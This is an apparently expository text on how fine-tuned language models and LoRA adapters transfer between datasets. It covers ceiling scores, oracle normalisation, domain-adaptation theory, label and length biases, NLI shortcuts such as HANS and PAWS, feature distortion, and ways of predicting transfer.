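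A model trained on the target dataset can learn its annotators' errors if they follow a pattern. Suppose the annotators labelled 60 sarcastic complaints in a test set of 1,000 as praise, and did the same in the training data. A target-trained model that learned this habit would score up to six points above a transferred model that classified those complaints correctly. Part of the target drop would then come from the transferred model's unfamiliarity with the annotators' habits. A dataset's training and test labels can also follow different habits, as HatEval's do, and then even the ceiling is measured under a shift between the two.

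Tuning can also bias the measured gap. Calderon and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each classification model and source domain, and chose the best on that domain's validation data, so the ceilings were tuned as thoroughly as the transferred models. Koh and colleagues chose the settings that scored best under the shift and reused them for the in-distribution runs. They warn that their in-distribution scores are therefore slightly low and the gaps slightly underestimated.

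Results vary from run to run because the random seed sets the starting weights of a new layer and the order of the training examples. Koh and colleagues trained each model at least three times. On the toxic comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 for the average score but 3.6 for the score on the worst-served group. Calderon and colleagues found that during training, the average scores settled after a few passes through the data, while the lowest score across domains kept fluctuating. A transferred score may therefore need several runs even when one is enough for the source score.

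The base score needs the same care. For GPT-4o mini on WDC, Steiner and colleagues report a score without fine-tuning of 81.61 in three tables and 77.44 in a fourth. Their transfer matrix lists 84.38 after fine-tuning, but elsewhere they report 83.41 for ordinary fine-tuning and 84.38 for a variant that also trains on explanations, so the matrix seems to contain the wrong row. The model fine-tuned on Abt-Buy scored 82.69 on WDC, so its transfer gain ranges from 39% to nearly 90%, depending on which published scores are used.

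A report of a ceiling should therefore state how many target examples the model had, how the training settings were chosen, and the mean and spread over several runs. It should give the base, transferred, source and ceiling scores as plain numbers, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. A transfer gain adds little when the ceiling is only a point or two above the base score, because the variation between runs could be as large as the gap in the denominator. If a model trained on another dataset beats the ceiling, that score should be reported too, since it is better evidence of what the base model can do.

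### Oracle adapters

Research on choosing between many LoRA adapters uses the same idea. When a shared collection has a separate adapter for each task, a *routing* system picks one or more of them for each question. These systems are usually compared with an "oracle", the adapter trained on the task the question comes from. It is called an oracle because choosing it requires knowing the task, which a real system has to guess.

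Oracle normalisation divides a system's score by the oracle's score on each task and averages the ratios. If an adapter from another task gets 70% where the oracle gets 80%, its normalised score is 87.5%. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised score of 101.2% for its routing system, although it describes picking the perfect adapter as the upper bound.

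A normalised score above 100% means that something beat the oracle, the adapter trained on the task itself. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using 48 adapters for Llama 2. In one test, the system could not use the adapter for the question's own task and had to combine adapters from other tasks. On coreference, which means working out what a word such as "she" refers to, it got 64.0% right with the 7B model, while the oracle got 53.0%, giving a normalised score of 121%.

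That oracle may have been weak, because with the 13B version of Llama 2, the coreference oracle scored 76.0% and the system without it 60.0%. The test has only about 50 questions per task (2,395 across 48 tasks), so an 11-point difference on one group of tasks could also be partly due to chance. Averaged over all the groups, the 7B oracles led by 58.2 to 47.7. The system also combined several adapters, so even a real advantage over the oracle would not show that any single adapter from another task was better.

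An oracle exists only for tasks that have a trained adapter. D Souza and colleagues also tested on school mathematics and computer code, for which the collection had no adapter, so they could compare the system only with the base model and other systems.

A normalised score leaves out the base model, so it can be fairly high even when transfer is negative. Suppose the base model gets 60% right, the oracle 80% and an adapter from another task 55%. The adapter's normalised score is 69% (55/80), but its transfer gain is −25% (−5/20) because it made the model worse. D Souza and colleagues report results on the 48 tasks for the oracles but not the base model, so readers can see how far the borrowed adapters fell short of the oracles but not whether they helped.

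## Why fine-tuning on one dataset can hurt on another

A borrowed adapter can leave a model worse than it was, and a result from learning theory helps to sort the possible reasons. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a two-label classifier that someone trains on one dataset and applies to another:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

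The source error is the share of source texts that the classifier gets wrong. The full version adds a fourth term, which shrinks as the samples used to estimate the distance grow.

The distance measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can differ between the source and target datasets. Any two classifiers that a given type of model could produce disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all such pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of film reviews and 22% of tweets, the gap is 20 points and the distance is at least 0.4. Measuring the distance doesn't require labeled texts.

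The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the one that minimizes this sum.

The proof compares the transferred classifier with the joint one. The transferred classifier's target error is at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target texts. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source texts plus half the distance. They disagree on a source text only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement rate on source texts is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the limit.

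λ is large when similar texts get different labels. Suppose both datasets contain the same reviews, and a fifth of them have three stars. The source counts these as positive and the target counts them as negative. Any classifier gives each review one answer, so it is wrong about every three-star review in one dataset or the other, and λ is at least 0.20. Better training on the source can't reduce λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the related point that bringing two sets of texts closer together may not be enough if no classifier does well on both.

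λ can be small even when the datasets' labeling rules conflict, if their texts are visibly different. A large model could learn to count three stars as positive for films and negative for kettles. But if a model can easily tell film reviews from kettle reviews, the distance is close to its maximum of 2, and the upper limit on error exceeds 100%. For modern language models, the formula is therefore more useful for identifying causes of error than for calculating it. It also has no term for the base model, so you can't use it to tell whether transfer is positive or negative.

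### A transfer matrix for nine adapters

Krishna and colleagues looked for causes by measuring transfer between datasets. They trained nine adapters in the same way as the film-review one, each on a different dataset, and tested every adapter on every dataset, usually with 2,000 examples. The datasets cover mathematics, programming, paraphrases (PAWS), inference (MNLI), toxicity and sentiment. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

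The table gives accuracies for sentiment and toxicity. The toxicity texts come from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. The last row is calculated from the label shares that Krishna and colleagues list.

| Fine-tuned on ↓ / tested on → | IMDB | Flipkart | Amazon | Pile toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 51.45 | 63.55 | 31.80 | 38.45 |
| IMDB | **91.45** | 85.55 | 31.40 | 46.35 |
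| Flipkart | 77.15 | **92.65** | 38.70 | 49.10 |
| Flipkart, rebalanced | 57.80 | – | 38.80 | 50.05 |
| Amazon | 69.05 | 39.95 | **61.25** | 47.90 |
| Pile toxicity | 51.00 | 83.90 | 32.80 | **85.25** |
| Always the commonest label | 50 | 81.2 | 20 | 50 |

Training on a similar topic did not always help. The Amazon adapter lost 23.6 points on Flipkart, although both datasets contain product reviews, while the toxicity adapter gained 20.35 points. The largest losses came from adapters not in this table. On Flipkart, the PAWS adapter scored 12.10% and the MNLI adapter 5.85%, compared with 63.55% for the base model. Neutral reviews make up 4.9% of Flipkart, and "neutral" is also an MNLI label, so the MNLI adapter may have labeled almost every review neutral.

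Krishna and colleagues conclude that statistical properties of the source dataset, such as how common each label is, often matter more than its subject.

### Label frequencies and text length

Under prior shift, a classifier keeps leaning towards the labels that were common in its source dataset.

To test this, Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart data from about 20% to 50% and trained another adapter on the result. (Their list of datasets gives the original shares as 13.9% negative and 4.9% neutral.) The original Flipkart adapter scored 77.15% on IMDB, and the rebalanced one scored 57.80%.

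They suggest that the natural imbalance helps on targets with a similar distribution, such as IMDB. But they also report that half the IMDB reviews are positive and half negative, so based on label frequencies alone, the rebalanced adapter should do better there.

Their other explanation, review length, fits better. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, while IMDB reviews have similar lengths for both labels. An adapter trained on Flipkart could therefore learn to treat long reviews as negative and misjudge long, enthusiastic film reviews. Both adapters answered "negative" too often on IMDB, and the rebalanced one did so more.

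In the ordinary adapter, the bias toward "positive" and the bias toward labelling long reviews "negative" may have partly cancelled out. Flipkart has about 5.8 positive reviews for every negative one. Suppose the adapter learned from Flipkart that a review as long as a typical film review has four times the usual odds of being negative. The odds for such a review would still be about 1.5 to 1 in favour of "positive". After rebalancing, which makes the starting odds even, they would be 4 to 1 in favour of "negative". Correcting the label frequencies would then have removed the bias that was offsetting the length cue.

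This account is consistent with the results, but Krishna and colleagues did not isolate it, and rebalancing also changes which reviews the adapter sees. Cutting the IMDB reviews to the length of Flipkart reviews would test it directly. If the account is right, the rebalanced adapter should then improve.

Length biases can also come from the base model. Krishna and colleagues found that the base model tended to label shorter IMDB reviews as positive even before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning could strengthen or change such biases.

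### Scores that a constant answer would match

Much of the apparent transfer in the matrix turns out not to be transfer. The three sentiment datasets have different numbers of labels, so a model fine-tuned on one may score poorly on another because the labels differ or because the texts do.

On Flipkart, the IMDB adapter beat always answering "positive" by only four to five points. The toxicity adapter beat that baseline by under three points, and may have learned little more than to give one of the permitted answers. On the toxicity set, the sentiment adapters scored 8 to 11 points higher than the base model but still did no better than random guessing.

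The clearest case is the PAWS column, where four adapters that were not trained on a paraphrase task scored almost the same: IMDB 55.40%, Amazon 55.45%, Flipkart 55.55% and Pile 56.35%. The base model scored 46.30%, so all four appear to show positive transfer of about nine or ten points.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that 44.2% of the pairs in its Wikipedia part are paraphrases. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would therefore score about 55.8% there, in the middle of the cluster. Krishna and colleagues instead list PAWS as half paraphrases, which would put a constant answer at 50%.

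Other scores in the column support this. Both mathematics adapters scored exactly 44.55%, which is what always answering "paraphrase" would score if 44.55% of the test pairs were paraphrases. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would then score 55.45%, which is exactly what the Amazon adapter and a smaller Llama model with worked examples in its prompt scored. The simplest explanation is that each model gave nearly every pair the same answer, and that fine-tuning on reviews changed which answer it gave.

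The paper also gives conflicting scores for the Flipkart adapter on toxicity, 49.10% in the main matrix and 39.10% in the table on rebalancing. Krishna and colleagues use the lower score to argue that balanced labels help on toxicity, because the rebalanced adapter scored 50.05%. With the higher score, the gain is under one point.

The other conflict concerns the Amazon adapter.

| Amazon adapter tested on | Main matrix | Label-error experiment | Trained with wrong labels |
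|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart | 39.95 | 15.85 | 16.75 |
| IMDB | 69.05 | 48.65 | 48.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.97 | 3.34 | 4.02 |

Krishna and colleagues don't explain the difference between the first two columns. A change in the training run, the prompt or the scoring could have caused it. In their label-error experiment, which tested whether correct labels matter, an adapter trained on deliberately wrong labels did about as well on the other datasets as one trained on correct labels. Both were at chance on IMDB and far below the base model on Flipkart, so this is weak evidence that correct labels don't matter.

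### Shortcuts

A shortcut, such as the length cue, is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the source dataset without being the reason for it. A classifier that relies on a shortcut and one that relies on meaning agree on most source texts, so they are hard to tell apart on the source test set. But they can disagree on a large share of the target texts, and Ben-David and colleagues' distance measures this change in disagreement between the datasets.

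Natural language inference has the best-studied shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI answered "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Of the MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 were labelled entailment and 261 were not. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier could label them correctly by learning a second shortcut.

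They built a test set, HANS, from sentence templates. It has 30,000 pairs for three versions of the rule, and in half of them the rule gives the wrong answer. HANS has two labels, so they counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". The BERT model they fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its accuracies on HANS were:

| Shortcut | Pair where it fails | BERT, where the shortcut works | BERT, where it fails |
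|---|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis words are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

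The average is about 55%, compared with 50% for always answering "entailment". These figures come from one model, and HANS scores can differ a lot between training runs.

BERT could learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-style examples to the training data, it scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the extra examples, its scores on those types ranged from 0% on one kind of passive sentence to 100% on sentences with subject and object swapped. The failure was therefore due at least in part to the training data, which contained few examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

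HANS consists of artificial sentences chosen to defeat a particular rule, so it exaggerates the loss on ordinary text. But word overlap can also lower accuracy when a classifier moves between real datasets. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Quora question pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. Its accuracy was over 90% on Quora's own test pairs and 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Only 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would have been almost as accurate. In the Quora data, about 80% of the pairs with identical words are paraphrases. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy on PAWS to 85%.

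A classifier can also ignore half the input. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small model on SNLI with the premises removed. It still labelled 61.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% for the same model with both sentences. It beat guessing because people who write false hypotheses tend to use certain words, such as "not" and "never".

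Some tasks offer fewer shortcuts than others. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in the training texts and kept those statistically linked to a label. Another model then rewrote each text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and they checked whether the classifier's probability for the linked label fell. Of the ten patterns they kept for MNLI, BERT relied on nine, including word overlap and negation. RoBERTa relied on six, and did not rely on the patterns linked to "contradiction" that BERT used. For sentiment, on SST-2 and IMDB, they found none that the classifiers relied on. This fits the small average losses that Calderon and colleagues measured between review domains, though the search could miss patterns that the language model did not propose.

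### Shortcuts in current models

Models larger and newer than BERT and RoBERTa still respond to the same cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3.8-27B, by deleting words from inference pairs. A person often can't label a pair without its nouns, so if a model still scores above chance, some other cue must remain.

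The reported figures are the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps when nouns are removed. For example, a model that scores 90% on intact sentence pairs with three possible labels and 70% without nouns keeps (70 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3), or about 65%. On MNLI, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% without nouns. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses specifically to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%.

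Models may have memorised MNLI, which has been public for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia sentences written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs followed MNLI's instructions to annotators, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the pairs that avoided the cues.

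The same models scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free pairs, so they did not need the cues, a large change from BERT's results on HANS. The evidence is limited because most of the new pairs had only one annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The eight models also answered from prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how a current model would do on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI. That fine-tuning might strengthen the model's reliance on cues.

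A base model can have shortcuts even before fine-tuning. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), open models completed sentences with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Their internal scores responded to the "not", but certain attention heads, components that move information between words, pushed the familiar answer above the correct one. Switching off some of these heads largely restored the expected answers. The researchers traced the bias to pre-training.

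### Damaged features

Besides adding shortcuts, fine-tuning might damage what the base model had already learned. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* by comparing full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new classification head and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

They proved the effect for a simple linear network, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose each review has two measurements, x₁ for praise in film language ("gripping") and x₂ for praise in kettle language ("boils fast"), and the correct score is x₁ + x₂. The pre-trained model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v, so the best v is 1. The source dataset contains only film reviews, so x₂ is always 0.

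Linear probing changes only v, which moves to 1, and the classifier then scores both kinds of review correctly. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1. With very small training steps, it ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. b₂ stays at 1 because the film reviews contain no information about it. Film praise of strength 1 still scores 1, so the classifier fits the source perfectly, but kettle praise of strength 1 now scores 0.79 because the feature responds more strongly to film praise than to kettle praise.

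In experiments on ten pairs of datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on the source data and 59.3% on the shifted data, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Kumar and colleagues also trained the head first and then the whole model, which beat both methods with 85.7% and 68.9%. In our example, if the head starts at v = 1, fine-tuning has nothing to correct, so the feature stays intact.

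All ten pairs are image datasets. The effect also depends on good pre-trained features and a large shift. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the shifted data when pre-training was weaker (71% against 66%), and also on the two targets that closely copied their source.

For text, this mechanism should be strongest in a classifier with a new, untrained head. A language model that answers in words already has a trained output layer, so its features may need to change less. Fixed features don't guarantee good transfer. Tran and colleagues kept their language models fixed, and the smallest Qwen model still scored 0.309 on financial sentences.

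### Features that survive

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found less damage than expected when they fine-tuned image classifiers on only some of the classes the models could already recognise. In one example, accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from about 23% to about 3%, while accuracy on the included classes rose by roughly 60 points.

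The features were tested separately from the output layer by averaging the features of held-out images in each class and giving each test image the class with the nearest average. By this method, fine-tuning improved accuracy even on the classes absent from the fine-tuning data. The model could still distinguish the absent classes from one another, but its output scores for the trained classes had become too high, so it almost never chose an absent one. Adding a constant to the scores of the absent classes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

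Kumar and colleagues mostly kept the same classes but changed the kind of image, for example by testing a model trained on sketches on photographs. Mai and colleagues left out some classes without changing the kind of image. Moving a film-review classifier to tweets resembles the first study because the kind of text changes. Moving a two-label IMDB adapter to Flipkart also resembles the second, because Flipkart has neutral reviews and the adapter has no neutral label.

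Mai and colleagues got their most reliable results with a simple training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a more complex algorithm, poorly chosen settings did noticeable damage. Researchers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, as Krishna and colleagues did with their adapters, so the reassuring result may not carry over to text.

### Telling the explanations apart for text

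Skewed output scores are easy to correct. Suppose a classifier gives four reviews scores of −0.5, −1, −3 and −4, where a score above zero means "positive". The first two reviews are positive and the others negative. The classifier labels all four negative, so its accuracy is 50%. Subtracting the average score, −2.1, gives 1.6, 1.1, −0.9 and −1.9, which makes all four labels correct. The AUC is perfect both before and after the correction, because both positive reviews score higher than both negative ones.

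Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied this correction to large language models by subtracting each answer's average score over the whole test set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs after their nouns were deleted. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance without the correction and 49% with it. Deleting the nouns caused that skew, though, and the correction has not shown what fine-tuning does.

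Three tests on target texts could separate damaged features, shortcuts and skewed scores. The table lists what each would be expected to show.

| Test on the target dataset | Damaged features | Shortcut | Skewed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each label's average score | little change | little change | accuracy recovers |
| Compare the AUC with the base model's | lower | lower | as good or better |
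| Train a new head on the fixed features of each model, using target labels | worse than with the base model's features | as good or better | as good or better |

The first test needs no labelled data, but it assumes that the classes are about equally common. On Flipkart, where four in five reviews are positive, it would lead the classifier to label too many reviews negative. The third test needs enough labelled target texts to train and check the heads.

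Some text results suggest that skewed scores are not the whole explanation. Shubeli and colleagues' hate-speech checkpoints had an average AUC of only 0.672 on other datasets, and adding a constant to every score would not change this AUC. The low AUC could reflect conflicting labels, since the three datasets define hate differently, but it could also reflect shortcuts or damaged features.

A length cue could shift all the scores together or also change their order. If almost all IMDB reviews are long by Flipkart's standards, the cue lowers nearly every score by a similar amount, and subtracting the average score would correct the rebalanced adapter's low accuracy of 57.80%. If the cue's effect keeps growing with length, it would also rank long positive reviews below short negative ones, and the correction would help much less. The accuracies that Krishna and colleagues report can't distinguish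 these cases, but the AUC on the same 2,000 reviews could.

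## Whether transfer can be predicted

Computing an AUC requires labelled target texts, which someone browsing a model hub may not have. But they have the accuracy on the model card, some description of the training data and perhaps scores on other datasets. Any of these might help predict the target score.

A predictor of transfer can work for choosing between models fine-tuned on the same source dataset but fail for choosing between models fine-tuned on different source datasets, or the reverse.

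### Accuracy on the source dataset

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested them on both and plotted the two scores against each other. On many pairs, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation in scores on the second dataset that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a later imitation of it. It was 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years.

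The line is straight only after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on the source and 65% and 75% on the target. Their transformed scores are 0.84 and 1.28 on the source and 0.39 and 0.67 on the target, so the slope is about 0.66. A third model that scores 95% on the source has a transformed score of 1.64. Its predicted transformed score on the target is 0.91, or an accuracy of about 82%.

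Miller and colleagues found that longer training, more training data or different training settings changed a model's accuracy but kept it on the same line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. Source accuracy is therefore a good predictor of which of several models trained on one source will do best on the target. But the line differs between pairs of datasets, and finding it requires target scores for at least two models.

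Some pairs of datasets showed no linear relationship between accuracy on one and accuracy on the other. In one pair, models learned to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and were then tested on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. In a wildlife dataset, models pretrained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch, whose line fitted poorly (R² of 0.536, against 0.881 for the pretrained models).

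None of this helps with choosing between sources, because every model on a line has the same training data. Steiner and colleagues' entity-matching matrix shows how that choice can go wrong. The five transferred models compare as follows on Abt-Buy, a product dataset.

| Source dataset | F1 on the source | F1 on Abt-Buy |
|---|---|---|
| DBLP-ACM (academic papers) | 97.42 | 58.02 |
| DBLP-Scholar (academic papers) | 92.95 | 65.71 |
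| WDC (products) | 69.19 | 81.78 |
| Walmart-Amazon (products) | 65.65 | 86.24 |
| Amazon-Google (products) | 50.00 | 67.48 |

The two models with the best source scores perform worst on Abt-Buy. Their high scores mostly reflect how easy academic records are to match. Calderon and colleagues' results on inference support the same conclusion.

### One hundred copies of one classifier

If accuracy on the line holds, models with equal source scores should transfer equally well. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

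They then tested all 100 models on HANS, a test set designed so that word-overlap shortcuts fail. Accuracy was fairly similar across models in five of its six main categories. In the sixth, where all the hypothesis words appear in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The simplest examples in that category swap subject and object, as in the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The earlier HANS paper reported 16% in the sixth category for a single BERT model, but another fine-tuning run could have scored very differently.

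The 1.2-point spread in MNLI scores barely helps to tell these models apart, because it is only slightly larger than chance would produce. Two models disagree on about 680 of the 9,815 examples. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, their scores would typically differ by up to 26 examples, or about 0.3 points, and the gap between the best and worst of 100 models would be about one point.

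In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers 60,000 times with the same procedure, split the test set in half, and compared each model's scores on the two halves. Models that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02%, so the "best" run on ordinary test data was mostly lucky. The runs differed in quality when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. If text classifiers behave the same way, retraining until the source score looks good achieves little, even though the choice of run can matter a lot on the target.

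### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found structure in those solutions by mixing the weights of pairs of McCoy's models:

θ(α) = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. At each step they measured the mixed model's *loss*, the error score that training tries to reduce, on MNLI. The two models lie in the same basin if the loss stays low throughout, but a barrier separates them if it rises in between. Suppose the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 0.60. The average of the two models' losses is 0.42, so the barrier at the halfway point is 0.18 high.

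Juneja and colleagues first compared the five best and five worst models on the HANS word-overlap examples. Models within each group connected smoothly, but a loss barrier separated the two groups. They then grouped the models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. Group membership predicted accuracy on the word-overlap examples much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did, though sharpness is a more traditional indicator. Models trained on Quora question pairs also fell into groups that predicted their accuracy on PAWS pairs.

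The barriers are attractive as a predictor because they can be measured with source data alone. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues had similar success with another source-only test in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy only slightly unless the join came in the last quarter of the layers, so the two kinds of model seem to diverge near the end of the network.

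Neither test helps much if someone has only one downloaded checkpoint, because both need a collection of models fine-tuned from the same base on the same data. Someone also has to test a few of those models on hard examples to learn which group is which. Which group is better may also depend on the target dataset. In Juneja and colleagues' results, models that did well on another part of HANS, which concerns complete grammatical units, tended to be in the group that relied on word overlap.

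### Success on a third dataset

If source accuracy can't distinguish two checkpoints, their scores on another dataset might. If an NLI model does well on one unfamiliar test set, a user might assume it has learned inference properly and will do well on the next.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested that assumption with two families of open models, OPT (2022) and OLMo2 (2024), with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI to answer "yes" for entailment and "no" otherwise. They then tested each model on the other of those two datasets and on six more: SciTail (from science exams), WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to), RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. To limit differences in annotation rules, they removed all neutral examples, which left a chance score of 50%.

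The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family, using the checkpoint with the best source score. Bold marks the source dataset.

| Tested on | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | **89.0** | **87.4** | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 | **96.1** | **98.0** |
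| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing, so its MNLI score was a poor guide to its PAWS score. Accuracy on the training dataset also didn't show whether the OPT or OLMo2 family would transfer better. When trained on MNLI, the two are within two points of each other on MNLI itself, but OPT leads by 21 points on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by 18 on PAWS.

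Some of the gaps may be unreliable because scores varied a lot with only three runs and 128 training examples. OLMo2 32B's 81.8% on SNLI had a spread of 24.8 points either way. A good inference model could also lose some points on PAWS through concept shift, because PAWS labels paraphrases, and one sentence can entail another without being a paraphrase of it. The table has no scores for the base models, so it doesn't show which of these transfers are positive.

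### Partial correlation, step by step

A table of final scores can't show whether two test sets measure the same ability, because better models tend to score higher on everything. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether success on one test set goes with success on another beyond what source accuracy already explains. They saved checkpoints throughout each training run and scored all of them on every dataset. For each test set they then did the following:

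1. Fit a curve that predicts the test score from the source score.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint. The remainder, called the residual, is how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its source accuracy would suggest.
3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for one test set and those for another.

The result is the partial correlation. If s_t is the source score at checkpoint t and f_d is the curve for test set d, the residual is e_t = (score on d at t) − f_d(s_t). The following invented example has four checkpoints, two test sets and straight lines for the curves.

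| Source score | Score on A | Predicted A | Residual A | Score on B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 67 | 68 | −1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 75 | 76 | −1 |

The scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.82, but all of this agreement comes from the model getting better at the task in general. The residuals after accounting for the source score have a correlation of −0.67, so between two checkpoints with the same source score, the one that does better on A would tend to do worse on B.

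Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the real partial correlations. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI gave similar results to training on MNLI. Fitting straight lines instead of flexible curves also changed the results little. So a user who knew that HANS and ANLI had a positive partial correlation for one model could not assume the same for another.

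During training, OPT's scores on the unfamiliar datasets rose and fell by large, mostly unpredictable amounts, while OLMo2's did not. For a model like OPT, a few more training steps could change which checkpoint looks best on a third dataset. This instability may be a feature of older models, but two families are too few to tell.

The study covers only inference tasks, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pre-training, because most of their checks were inconclusive. The correlations compare checkpoints along a training run, so they are only indirect evidence about how to choose between finished models from different people. The models were trained on only 128 examples, far fewer than most published classifiers. A model trained on 10,000 might behave more consistently, or it might have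 learned the shortcuts in its source dataset more thoroughly.

### Similarity between the datasets

Judging transfer by how similar two datasets are requires no model scores. The simplest numerical version is TextEmb, from *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It runs every text in a dataset through BERT, which turns each into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. The similarity of two datasets is the cosine of the angle between their averages, where 1 means the averages point in the same direction.

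TextEmb ignores the labels, which limits what it can predict. Two datasets with the same reviews would have a similarity of 1 even if one counted three stars as positive and the other as negative. Krishna and colleagues also found that similarity often failed to explain transfer between their datasets.

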